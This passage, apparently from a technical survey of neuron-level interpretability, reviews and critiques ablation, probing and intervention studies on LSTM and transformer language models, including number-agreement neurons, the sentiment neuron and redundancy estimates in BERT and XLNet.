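| Present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Modifying a single neuron was enough to change tense. Of 1,225 words with past-tense translations, 820 changed to the present and only 85 stayed in the past. Most of the others no longer matched a word with either tense. The best setting lowered the BLEU score by about two points. Some drop would occur even if the method worked perfectly, because the human translation used for scoring keeps the original tense.

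Changing the neuron changed the output, which is stronger evidence that the model uses the neuron than a probe can provide. However, some published examples needed extreme values. An LSTM neuron's activations always lie between −1 and 1, but Bau and colleagues set the tense neuron to −20 in a French example and to −50 in a Chinese one. These results show that the decoder responds to the neuron, but not that the neuron controls tense at its normal values. Their Spanish example is more convincing, because setting the neuron to 0, as in an ordinary ablation, changed "supported" from past to present. They chose these examples by hand. Setting random neurons to equally extreme values would have shown how specific the effect is.

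They suggest that number and gender were harder to change because more neurons share the information, although setting more than five neurons didn't help. Gender may also have been harder to change because a Spanish noun usually has a fixed gender, so the model can often change it only by choosing another noun. In one example, the translation of "parties" changed from the feminine "partes" to the masculine "partidos", which usually means political parties. A low success rate could therefore reflect a lack of suitable synonyms, even if one neuron carried all the information about gender.

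## Neurons for grammatical number and sentiment in recurrent language models

The clearest evidence that a single recurrent neuron can have a specific function comes from language models, which predict the next word or character rather than assign tags. In the two best-known cases, a pair of neurons holds the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, and a single neuron tracks whether a review is favourable. Later tests found some of the same information in other neurons in both cases.

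### Removing 1,300 neurons one at a time

An English verb in the present tense agrees with its subject, as in "the boy greets" and "the boys greet". Agreement is harder to predict when another noun comes between them. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to match "boys", not "car". Lakretz and colleagues gave a language model the beginnings of such sentences and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two forms of the verb. They counted a sentence as correct if the right form was more probable, so guessing would score 50%.

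The model had two LSTM layers of 650 neurons each and was trained on Wikipedia text. The test used 600 sentences, generated from templates, for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Lakretz and colleagues set each of the 1,300 neurons to zero in turn and repeated the test. Zeroing neuron 776 or 988, both in the second layer, had the largest effects on accuracy. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and a dash marks a fall of less than 10%, for which the paper gives no exact value.

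| Test sentences | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets the guy | 100 | – | – |
| the boys greet the guy | 100 | – | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets the guy | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet the guy | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| the boy near the car greets the guy | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets the guy | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
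| the boys near the car greet the guy | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet the guy | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| Natural sentences from a corpus | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

In the template sentences, removing neuron 776 greatly reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing neuron 988 did so only when it was singular. No other neuron's removal consistently brought accuracy close to chance in sentences whose two nouns differed in number.

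This is stronger evidence for specialised neurons than the label-specific damage in Xin and colleagues' entity tagger. That experiment had no random baseline, but here the other 1,298 neurons serve as one. The sentences also differ only in ways the experimenters chose, so the damage is easier to interpret. Lakretz and colleagues report that their main findings held when they retrained the model from different starting weights.

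The two neurons also matter when no second noun interferes. Accuracy fell when three words, none of them a noun, separated the subject from the verb, and removing neuron 776 lowered it even when both nouns were plural. The distance between subject and verb seems to be part of the difficulty.

### How a neuron holds number past another noun

Lakretz and colleagues recorded the input, forget and output gates of both neurons while the model read the test sentences. In an idealised version of what they found, neuron 988 handles "the boy near the cars" like this:

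| Word | Input gate | Forget gate | Candidate value | Memory after the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| near | 0 | 1 | ignored | −1 |
| the | 0 | 1 | ignored | −1 |
| cars | 0 | 1 | ignored | −1 |

At "boy", the forget gate clears the old memory and the open input gate lets in a value that stands for "singular". The input gate then closes so that "cars" can't overwrite the value, and the forget gate stays at 1 to preserve it. After "cars", when the model has to predict the verb, the output gate opens and the neuron's activation becomes tanh(−1), about −0.76. If the neuron's output weights were −2 for "greets" and 2 for "greet", it would raise the score of "greets" by 1.5 and lower the score of "greet" by the same amount.

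The real neurons behave much like this. Their output weights separate singular from plural verb forms, unlike those of two arbitrary neurons. The main difference is that the input gate stays slightly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

The input gate of neuron 988 opens for singular subjects, and that of neuron 776 opens for plural ones. This helps explain the ablation results. After a plural subject, neuron 988 stores little in its memory, so setting it to zero has little effect.

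To find what controls these gates, Lakretz and colleagues looked for neurons whose activations predicted how deeply a word was embedded in the structure of its sentence, and they found a small group. One of them, neuron 1150, stays positive from the subject to the verb, even across an intervening clause with its own verb, and then drops sharply. Its weights to the forget gates of the number neurons, 776 and 988, are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the mean of all incoming weights, while its weights to their input gates are exceptionally negative. While neuron 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes both number neurons to keep their stored information and block new input.

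Removing the whole group of syntax neurons reduced accuracy on most of the tests with an intervening noun, compared with removing 1,000 random groups of the same size. Removing neuron 1150 alone did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance, despite its strong connections to the number neurons. Other neurons may also help control the gates. Alternatively, the zeros may have reached only the output layer; the paper doesn't specify. In that case, the test would have missed any effect of neuron 1150, because its output weights don't separate singular from plural verbs and it can affect agreement only through other neurons.

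### Number in the remaining neurons

Removing any single neuron did little harm in sentences such as "the boy greets the guy" or "the boy most probably greets the guy", so other neurons must be able to supply the number there. To find out how, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from all the neurons except 776 and 988. They trained it on activations at the subject and tested it at every later word, using only sentences whose two nouns differed in number.

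They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen plural-subject sentence a higher score for "plural" than a randomly chosen singular-subject one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the answers are always reversed. The AUC stayed fairly high for several words after the subject but fell to zero around the second noun. In "the boy near the cars", for example, the classifier's answer had switched to plural at "cars". The remaining neurons therefore tracked the number of the latest noun, while classifiers that read only neuron 776 or only neuron 988 remained accurate throughout.

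Despite the fall to zero, the other neurons may still have encoded the subject's number. The classifier was trained on activations at the subject, and the information could have moved into a form that it couldn't detect. Training a new classifier at the second noun would be a fairer test, but the sentences would have to include pairs of nouns with the same number. Otherwise the classifier could succeed just by giving the opposite of the second noun's number. Still, the model's output layer uses the same weights at every word, so it would have difficulty using information that keeps changing form.

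Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such short-range neurons in the second layer, whose output weights also separate singular from plural verbs. Removing all ten together reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten. They also noticed that the two long-range neurons nearly always favoured the right verb, even in sentences the model got wrong. The short-range neurons may have outweighed them in those sentences, though nobody had tested this.

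### How the choice of sentences changes the result

Whether number information appears redundant depends on the test sentences. None of the 1,300 removals makes much difference in sentences like "the boys greet the guy", which suggests that number is redundant or widely distributed. Results from sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy" suggest instead that plural number depends on one neuron. Both conclusions are correct for the sentences that support them. Just after the subject, several neurons carry its number and can substitute for each other. After an intervening noun such as "car", the substitutes carry the wrong number, and only the long-range neurons still favour the right verb.

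A mixed test set can hide the effect. If 5% of the sentences had a plural subject followed by a singular noun, and neuron 776 mattered only for those, removing it would lower overall accuracy by only 0.05 × 44 = 2.2 points. Scoring each label separately was enough to reveal such damage in the entity tagger. Here the experimenter also has to group sentences by structure, because two sentences that need the same verb form can depend on different neurons.

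Researchers who tested only natural sentences could easily have missed neuron 988. Removing it changed accuracy on those sentences by less than 10%, while removing neuron 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%. In the template sentences, removing neuron 988 had lowered accuracy by 33 points when a plural noun followed a singular subject. If such sentences made up less than 30% of the natural test set and no others were affected, the overall loss would stay below ten points.

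Templates have the opposite weakness. They use only 20 subject and object nouns and 15 verbs, and they make the difficult case as common as the easy one. They help show what a neuron can do, but not how often the model relies on it in ordinary text.

### Removing up to ten neurons from Italian models

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues repeated the experiment in Italian. They used an existing model with the same two layers of 650 neurons and trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights. They also tested gender, since Italian adjectives agree with the subject in gender, as in "il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("the boy next to the woman is short").

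For each model, they removed each neuron individually and ranked them by the damage this caused. They then removed the top neuron, the top two, and so on up to the top ten. The hardest case for number was again a plural subject followed by a singular noun. Average accuracy over the 20 models reached chance after two removals, and no model needed more than three. For gender, accuracy fell sharply after one removal, and three brought it close to chance, at 56% for masculine subjects followed by feminine nouns and 52% for the reverse.

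Removing a single neuron could bring the English model down to chance accuracy, but not any of the Italian models. In the existing Italian model, removing the top-ranked neuron, 815, lowered accuracy in the hardest case from 94% to 75%, so other neurons partly backed it up. The second-ranked neuron also held plural number across the intervening words, but less reliably, and the third didn't clearly do so. The ranking came from removing neurons one at a time, so two neurons that fully backed each other up might rank near the bottom. Reaching chance could therefore take fewer removals than the ranking suggests, though at least two.

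As they removed more neurons, average accuracy in the hardest case continued to fall, to about 10%. This was well below chance, because the models chose the singular verb nine times out of ten. The latest noun in these sentences was singular, but the short-range neurons alone would not explain the result. A model that simply followed the latest noun would have done equally badly when a plural noun followed a singular subject, and all 20 models were more accurate in that case. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the models choose the singular by default. They found no similar default for gender.

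If a model has a default answer, the damage from removing a neuron may not show everything the neuron encodes. Neuron 815 encodes both numbers, with negative activation after singular subjects and positive activation after plural ones. But removing it did much less harm with singular subjects, where accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%, because the model tended to choose singular verbs by default. A researcher who had seen only the ablation results might have called it a "plural neuron". Seven of the 20 models had a top neuron that encoded both numbers in this way. In 12 others, the top neuron stored the subject's number across the intervening words but did not have opposite signs for singular and plural.

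Having so few long-range neurons should also limit what an undamaged model can do. In "the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids…", the model must store the number of "son" until "avoids" and the number of "girl" until "loves". If the long-range neurons are already storing the number of "son", they can't also store the number of "girl". Lakretz and colleagues therefore predicted that the models would fail on the inner verb. When the two subjects differed in number, the existing Italian model did worse than chance on that verb, usually giving it the number of the outer subject. It did better than chance when the inner subject was right next to its verb, where short-range neurons could help. This is good evidence for the neurons' function because it doesn't rely on zeroing neurons, which can have side effects.

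Lakretz and colleagues suggest that gates may lead an LSTM to keep simple features in single neurons. The model can protect grammatical number stored in one memory entry by controlling that entry's gates, whereas it would have to coordinate the gates of 50 entries if number were spread over all of them. They did not test this, for example by training similar models without gates.

### "Controller" and "integrator" neurons

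Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, looked for neurons that retain any kind of earlier context. They used the same English model in which Lakretz and colleagues had found neurons 776 and 988. They gave the model the same words after two different beginnings and measured how many words it took for the difference in each neuron's activation to fall by half. Of the 635 neurons they could measure, about 70% took fewer than three words and about 13% took more than seven.

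Neuron 1150 took about seven words to lose information from the earlier context. Neurons 776 and 988 took only about three, although they are the model's long-range number neurons. This is probably because the shared words began after ", and" in sentences from *Anna Karenina*, where a new subject often follows soon and replaces the old number. A neuron can therefore hold information for as long as the grammar requires and still appear to lose it quickly on average.

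Chien and colleagues then chose two groups of neurons by their connections. The nine "controllers" formed a densely connected core with unusually strong weights to the gates. The ten "integrators" retained context for a long time, but their connections to the gates were close to the average pattern. The researchers removed each group and measured the probability the model assigned to the correct next word, then compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random neurons from the same layer. They tested the model on 100 batches of 1,000 tokens from Wikipedia.

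| Group removed | All words | Last word of each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Nine controllers | More harm than random (d = −4.85) | Less harm than random (d = 0.67) |
| Ten integrators | Less harm than random (d = 2.50) | More harm than random (d = −0.34) |

The value d is the difference from the random groups divided by the typical variation between batches, so it doesn't show how far the probabilities fell. A batch has far fewer last words than words overall, so its average for last words varies more. This would make d smaller in the right-hand column even if the probabilities changed by the same amount.

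Removing the integrators does less harm than removing random neurons on average over all words, but slightly more harm on last words, where more of the sentence is available as context. This reversal, the main result, fits the idea that the integrators accumulate context, but the effect is small (p = 0.017), and the paper doesn't report how many random groups it used. If it used only a few, some of the difference may depend on which neurons happened to be in them.

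The experiment supports a role for each group, but not for any individual neuron, because Chien and colleagues did not remove the neurons separately. The groups also generalize only partly to other models. A character-level model had controllers but no clear integrators, and a model with a different kind of gated unit also had no clear integrators. A smaller LSTM with 100 neurons per layer had some neurons resembling integrators, but its neurons with longer memories did not have a larger number of strong connections to the gates. The researchers did not test the effect of removing groups in these other models.

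### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a much larger recurrent model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. It had one layer of 4,096 neurons and predicted the text one byte at a time, which for English is usually one character. Training used no sentiment labels. Afterwards, the researchers ran labelled reviews through the model, took the memory values after the last character, and trained a linear classifier on them to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

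Radford and colleagues found one neuron that tracked sentiment far more clearly than they had expected of any single neuron. On film reviews from the IMDB website, its final values formed two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative reviews. A simple cut-off on this neuron classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 neurons. Radford and colleagues took the small gap to suggest that this neuron's value represents almost all the information the model retains about sentiment.

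Radford and colleagues also fixed the sentiment neuron at 1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews. The paper's samples are mostly favourable at 1 and mostly unfavourable at −1, though one of the samples at −1 begins "Great little item". This shows that the neuron affects what the model writes. Both values are within the neuron's normal range, so they are more realistic than the most extreme ones Bau and colleagues used to change verb tense. However, Radford and colleagues give only a handful of samples and no success rate. They could have measured one by having people or an independent classifier judge a few hundred generated reviews.

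In a character-level language model with 256 neurons, Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indications that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, found a neuron whose activation often peaks at the ends of words. They identified it from its activations and did not remove it, so its effect on the model's predictions is unknown.

### Predicting sentiment without the sentiment neuron

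The gap of 0.58 points shows that the other 4,095 neurons add little to the sentiment neuron. They could still contain much information about sentiment, since even an exact copy of the neuron would add nothing. The classifier could also have given near-copies little or no weight, because Radford and colleagues penalised the absolute size of its weights, as Dalvi and colleagues did with the λ₁ penalty in their probes.

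Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked this with the same trained model by training new classifiers on all the neurons, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone. The table shows their accuracy on four sets of reviews. SST and MR contain short film reviews, CR short product reviews, and IMDB much longer film reviews.

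| Neurons used | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points. On IMDB, the classifier without it was right on 91.77% of the reviews, and the classifier using only that neuron was right on 91.46%. Both must therefore have been right on at least 83% of the reviews, although they had no neurons in common. This is strong evidence of redundancy in the strict sense. The 0.11-point improvement on SST is weaker evidence for Donnelly and Roegiest's further claim that the neuron can make a classifier worse, because it amounts to only a few sentences in a data set of that size.

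They also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 neurons and tested them on SST. Most did better than the sentiment neuron alone, whose score fell in the lower tail of the distribution. The presence of the sentiment neuron in some sets can't explain this, because a random set of 100 includes it only about 2.4% of the time. In another test, they removed neurons cumulatively, starting with those that had the highest classifier weights, and accuracy stayed above the sentiment neuron's score until about 100 remained. That result is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whether "highest" ignores the sign of the weight. If the ranking took sign into account, the last 100 could include neurons with large negative weights, which would be very useful to the classifier.

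Donnelly and Roegiest conclude that a meaningful amount of information about sentiment lies outside the sentiment neuron, and their results support this well. They also write that the neuron doesn't contain all or most of the knowledge needed to detect sentiment, but the claim about "most" is hard to defend. If half the SST reviews are positive, guessing scores about 50%, and the neuron alone achieves over 90% of the improvement over guessing that all 4,096 neurons provide. A hundred neurons can beat it together even if most of them are poor predictors individually. Most of the model's neurons were poor predictors, although a few rivalled the sentiment neuron.

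Radford and colleagues' claim that a single neuron holds "almost all" of the sentiment information depends partly on the reviews they tested. On IMDB, where they measured it, the neuron does hold nearly everything a linear classifier can use, and relying on it alone raises the number of errors by about 11%. On the shorter reviews in SST, the increase is about 39%. Even the IMDB result doesn't show that the other neurons lack sentiment information.

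None of these classifiers shows whether the language model itself needs the neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest left the neuron out of the classifier's input, but it was still active while the model processed the reviews, and its value could affect every other neuron through the gates. Some of the redundant information may therefore have come from the sentiment neuron. Setting it to zero at every character and then retraining the classifier would show how much sentiment information the other neurons carry without it. Measuring how much worse the model then predicts the next character would show whether the model relies on the neuron.

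This kind of training seems to regularly produce a strongly predictive neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the model and found another one, as did Nvidia in a separate reproduction. Both neurons had the opposite sign to the original, which doesn't affect their usefulness.

The classifiers also depend heavily on how a review ends, because they use the neurons' values after the last character. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST review, accuracy with all the neurons fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72.16%. A classifier that used each neuron's average over the whole review was less accurate to begin with, at 88.03%, but neither word reduced its accuracy. On the long IMDB reviews, one added word did not harm accuracy, but ten did. The test didn't examine the sentiment neuron separately, but Radford and colleagues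 describe it as a running estimate of local sentiment, so an added word could well change it too. A neuron that mainly follows the latest opinion could still give over 90% accuracy if most reviews end with a clear verdict.

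## The same tests on pretrained recurrent and transformer models

In most work, models pretrained on large amounts of text have replaced LSTM taggers trained for a single task. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which are networks without recurrence. Each transformer layer updates every word's vector by mixing in information from other words' vectors (a step called attention) and then applying a small feedforward network.

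The results for LSTMs may not carry over to transformers. The LSTM neurons that stored a subject's number while the model read another noun relied on gates to protect their memory. A transformer has no such gates and doesn't need them for this purpose, because attention gives it direct access to the subject when it processes the verb.

"Neuron" also has two meanings in transformers. The first three studies below use it for one coordinate of the vector that a layer outputs for a word, while the more recent ones use it for a unit inside a layer's feedforward network.

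### Keeping a fifth of the neurons

In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) ran the masking test on four pretrained models. ELMo is recurrent, and T-ELMo is its transformer counterpart. BERT and XLNet are transformers of equal size that differ mainly in training. BERT learns to fill in hidden words, while XLNet learns to predict words in varying orders.

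For each model, they joined the outputs of all layers and trained a linear probe to predict parts of speech. They ranked the neurons by the probe's weights, using the elastic-net method described earlier for translation models. They then masked four fifths of the neurons in the probe's input. The table shows the probe's accuracy as a percentage.

| Model | Neurons kept | All neurons | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% |
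|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 614 of 3,072 | 96.5 | 83.0 | 30.8 | 15.6 |
| T-ELMo | 1,434 of 7,168 | 96.4 | 92.0 | 48.4 | 21.1 |
| BERT | 1,997 of 9,984 | 96.0 | 90.2 | 28.5 | 16.9 |
| XLNet | 1,997 of 9,984 | 96.1 | 92.3 | 58.2 | 44.6 |

The top neurons do best and the bottom ones worst in every model, as in the translation LSTMs. With random or bottom neurons, BERT's results are much closer to ELMo's than to XLNet's, so the results don't show a clear divide between recurrent models and transformers. With top neurons, ELMo has the lowest score of the models, but its top fifth is only 614 neurons, less than a third as many as BERT's.

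The scores also depend heavily on how the probe spreads its weights. When Durrani and colleagues retrained the probes on selected ELMo neurons, part-of-speech tagging and semantic tagging needed similar numbers of neurons, 368 and 307. But with a random fifth of ELMo's neurons, the part-of-speech probe was right on 30.8% of words and the semantic-tag probe on 75.8%, which makes semantic information look much more redundant.

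The results probably differ because the penalties on the probe's weights were chosen separately for each task. If the penalties spread the weights evenly, a random fifth of the neurons gives every tag roughly a fifth of its usual score, so the highest-scoring tag often stays the same. If a few neurons have most of the weight, a random fifth will miss most of them.

The same caution applies to Durrani and colleagues' results for supertagging, in which each word gets one of more than a thousand tags describing its grammatical role in the sentence. A random fifth of BERT's neurons gave 71.1% accuracy. They attribute this to redundancy, but it may be partly because the probe's weights are spread evenly.

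### How few neurons are enough

The retraining test is a better guide to what the neurons contain. Durrani and colleagues trained new probes on the top 1% of neurons, the top 2% and so on, until accuracy came within about half a point of the accuracy they got with all neurons. For part-of-speech tagging, they needed 368 neurons in ELMo, 400 in BERT, 400 in XLNet and 430 in T-ELMo.

The recurrent model and the transformers are alike in the absolute number of neurons, which is almost the same for ELMo and BERT. As a share of the model, that number is 12% for ELMo and 4% for BERT, but BERT has more than three times as many neurons, so the higher share is not good evidence that ELMo spreads the information more widely.

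The number of neurons needed depends on both the task and the permitted loss. With a loss limit of about two points, 153 neurons were enough in ELMo and 250 in BERT. Supertagging, with the stricter limit, required 1,014 neurons in ELMo, 1,500 in BERT and 2,365 in T-ELMo.

Durrani and colleagues also checked for memorisation with random tags, as Hewitt and Liang had done. The probe learned 81.6% of the random tags with all of BERT's neurons and 64.2% with the selected 400. They take this drop as a sign that the selection works. But a probe with 400 inputs has only 4% as many weights as one with 9,984, so it would probably memorise less whichever neurons it used. The right comparison would be a probe on 400 randomly chosen neurons.

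The models differed more in where the selected neurons were. BERT's came from every layer, while XLNet's and T-ELMo's came mostly from the lower layers. In XLNet, each tag also had fewer neurons and shared fewer of them with other tags. Of the four models, XLNet therefore seems the most likely to have specialised neurons, but this evidence comes from the probe's weights, and a probe can weight one neuron heavily even when several others carry the same signal. In all four models, interjections and the word "to" needed few neurons and plural proper nouns needed many. This resembles the contrast between months and nouns in the translation models.

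### What "85% redundant" counts

The best-known figure for redundancy in transformers comes from the 2020 paper by Dalvi and colleagues, who report that 85% of BERT's neurons are redundant. They recorded each neuron's activation on every word of a text and calculated the correlation r between every pair of neurons. They defined the distance between two neurons as

distance = 1 − |r|

so that neurons with perfectly matched or perfectly opposite activity have a distance of 0. Starting with each neuron in a group of its own, an algorithm then merged the closest groups until the average distance between the remaining ones exceeded a threshold. Dalvi and colleagues kept one random neuron from each group, trained a new classifier on those neurons, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on all 9,984. They did this for 11 tasks, of which four were tagging tasks and seven concerned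 whole sentences.

A threshold of 0.7 left 1,488 neurons on average, about 15% of the model. Average accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.3% for the full set. So, on average across these tasks, a newly trained classifier could do without about 85% of the neurons.

It is not the share of neurons that have a duplicate. A distance of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of 0.3, at which one neuron accounts for only 9% of the variation in another. The results for part-of-speech tagging with BERT show how much the threshold matters:

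| Distance threshold | Equivalent correlation | Neurons kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | – | 9,984 | 95.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 6,841 | 95.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2,556 | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,215 | 96.4% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 792 | 96.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 443 | 95.6% |

If "duplicate" means a correlation of around 0.9, grouping removes 31% of the neurons. At the threshold in the last row, a group can contain neurons whose activity is almost unrelated, yet the 443 neurons kept still give nearly full accuracy. We therefore can't conclude from accuracy after retraining that the discarded neurons resembled the ones kept. The 443 may together hold enough information about parts of speech, while much of the information in the other neurons is different and irrelevant to the task. At the same threshold, scores on two sentence tasks fell sharply, from 90.5% to 56.5% for sentiment accuracy and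 from 89.5% to 32.5% for judging how similar two sentences are.

Dalvi and colleagues report a higher figure for XLNet, 92%, and conclude that it is more redundant than BERT. The difference seems to come from the averaging, because the 830 neurons they give as XLNet's average are the mean for the four tagging tasks alone. Over all 11 tasks, their table gives a mean of about 1,514 neurons, an 85% reduction, which is the same as for BERT.

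Much of the overlap probably arises because each transformer layer adds its result to the vector it received, so coordinate 5 of one layer tends to resemble coordinate 5 of the next. At a stricter threshold of 0.3, about 95% of the groups contained neurons only from the same layer or adjacent ones. At thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8, there were 792 and 764 groups for part-of-speech tagging in BERT, and 833 and 773 in XLNet. Both models have 768 neurons per layer, so these totals are what one would expect if many groups consisted of the same coordinate in successive layers, though Dalvi and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

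Such copies are redundant for a classifier that reads all the layers at once, but they are not backups for the model. Zeroing a coordinate in layer 4 also removes the copy that layer 5 would have received.

### Duplicate neurons and irrelevant ones

Dalvi and colleagues' other main finding is that at least 92% of the neurons can be removed for any one task. They ranked the neurons for each task and looked for the smallest top-ranked group that kept at least 97% of the full accuracy. The largest group, for marking phrases with BERT, had 750 neurons, which left 92% unused.

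For part-of-speech tagging, BERT needed 290 of its 9,984 neurons to reach 94.3% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for the full set. The error rate therefore rose by about a third, from 4.3% to 5.7%, although the paper describes the removal as "without any loss". XLNet needed 280 neurons and lost only half a percentage point of accuracy.

The 9,694 neurons left out of BERT's group of 290 may duplicate the part-of-speech information in that group or be irrelevant to the task. The 92% figure includes both kinds. An experimenter could tell them apart by training a new probe on the 9,694 neurons alone.

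Their results for single layers come close to this test. Probes that read only layer 4 or only layer 8 of BERT were each right on 96.0% of words. Both must therefore have been right on at least 92% of the words, even though the two layers have no neurons in common. Probes on each single layer from the second to the twelfth were right on at least 95.1% of words.

The lowest layer, which represents the word before attention adds information from its neighbours, gave 89.6% accuracy. Most of the accuracy can therefore be achieved from the word's identity alone, as in the translation models. The later layers score about six points higher. This is good evidence that part-of-speech information exists in many places in BERT, but it does not show that the model could still tag words after losing one of them, because each layer is calculated from the one below.

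### Zeroing neurons while BERT runs

Antverg and Belinkov changed neurons inside a multilingual version of BERT, which has 768 neurons per layer, and let the remaining layers run. They studied attributes such as tense, number and gender. They set neurons to zero in one layer at a time, in the vectors of words that have a given attribute, then checked whether the model still output the same words.

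In most cases, zeroing about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, had no effect on the error rate. When errors appeared, they rarely involved the attribute in question. Many of the wrong words were common ones such as "and" and "if", and after 600 to 700 neurons were removed, most were meaningless punctuation. In some cases, removing neurons from the bottom of a ranking gave better results than removing them from the top, and overall the rankings hardly differed.

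BERT tolerated ablation much better than the LSTM, in which zeroing one neuron reduced accuracy on some sentences to chance, but the two models had very different tasks. Antverg and Belinkov did not hide any words, so BERT only had to reproduce a word it had received as input. The LSTM had to predict a verb it had not yet seen, in sentences designed to mislead it. BERT might be much more fragile if it had to fill in a hidden verb after "the boys near the car".

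They then tried shifting the neurons instead of zeroing them. To change a word's gender from masculine to feminine, for example, they calculated each neuron's average activation for both genders and moved the neuron in the direction of the feminine average:

new value = old value + α × (feminine average − masculine average)

The multiplier α was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and fell to 0 for the lowest-ranked. A change counted as a success if the model output a different form of the same word, such as "slept" for "sleeps".

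For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons changed the output for 49% of words, and 37% changed in the intended way. Zeroing the same 50 neurons caused errors on 1% of words, none of the intended kind. The neurons could therefore influence gender, although ablating them gave almost no sign of it.

### What this does to rankings from probes

Antverg and Belinkov compared three ways of ranking neurons. "Linear" ranks them by the weights of a linear probe, much as Durrani and colleagues did. "Gaussian" uses a probe that models activations with normal distributions, and at each step adds the neuron that most improves the probe. "Probeless", their own method, ranks neurons without a probe, by how much their average activations differ between values of the attribute.

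The table shows, for layer 2, the share of words that changed as intended and the number of neurons shifted by the time the share levelled off.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60 neurons) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

The Gaussian ranking was the best for probes that used small groups of neurons, but it was the least effective for changing the model's output. A ranking that finds good neurons for reading an attribute with a probe can therefore be poor at finding neurons for changing that attribute.

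The advantage of Probeless is harder to assess because the experiment favours it. For an attribute with two values, Probeless ranks neurons by the difference between their average activations for the two values, and the experiment shifts each neuron by a multiple of that same difference. Its top neurons therefore move further than those of the other rankings. Shifting the bottom Probeless neurons had no effect, but this is weak evidence because they hardly moved. Comparing groups of neurons shifted by the same total distance would be fairer. A multiplier of 8 also pushes the top neurons well beyond their usual average for the new value, so the success rates show how the neurons can affect the output when shifted that far.

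Antverg and Belinkov's probing experiments also show that a high score for the "top" neurons may reflect a good probe rather than a good ranking. They trained both kinds of probe with every ranking, in normal, reversed and random order, for 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. In about half of these, one kind of probe did better with neurons in random or even reversed order than the other kind did with its own top neurons. The Gaussian probe, for instance, was better at memorising which words had which tags. Judging a ranking therefore requires keeping the probe constant and varying only the order of the neurons. When they did this, probes generally did better with top neurons than with random ones, and better with random ones than with bottom ones.

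Probe-based rankings therefore still show where an attribute is easy to read, but BERT may not depend on the 400 neurons that are enough for a probe to identify parts of speech.

One of their findings does suggest that some neurons represent an attribute in general, rather than particular words. In layer 7, 70 of the top 100 Probeless neurons for number were the same in Spanish and French, compared with 13 expected by chance. Plurals in both languages often end in "-s", so spelling may account for part of the overlap.

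### Character, emotion and role neurons

Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved from reading tags with probes to removing neurons from language models that generate text or answer questions. The three experiments below all used transformers, so they can't show how newer recurrent designs, such as xLSTM and Mamba, respond to ablation. The experiments removed units inside the feedforward networks. Each unit's activation is multiplied by a fixed set of output weights and added to the word's vector, much as a neuron in the small entity tagger adds to the score of each label.

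Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, studied how models spell a word letter by letter, which is close to a labelling task with letters as labels. LLaMA3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, spelled 94.4% of 19,724 words and word fragments correctly. Hiraoka and Inui ranked its neurons for each letter position by multiplying each neuron's activation by the average slope of the correct letter's probability as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. The product estimates how much the probability would fall if that neuron alone were zeroed, so they didn't have to ablate every neuron separately.

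Hiraoka and Inui then removed the top 100 neurons for each letter position. Removing those for the first or second letter lowered accuracy only modestly, but removing those for the third letter or later did more harm. They suggest that later letters depend on neurons that use context, whereas the first letter is largely available from the vector that represents the whole word. Their other results support the claim about the first letter, since a probe could predict that letter from the vector with over 80% accuracy but did worse on each later letter.

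The ablation is weaker evidence. The paper had identified more neurons for the first letter than for any other position, so removing 100 may have left more substitutes. Later letters are also harder for the intact model, which makes them easier to disrupt. The paper does not report removing 100 random neurons, which would have shown how much of the harm comes from removing any 100 neurons.

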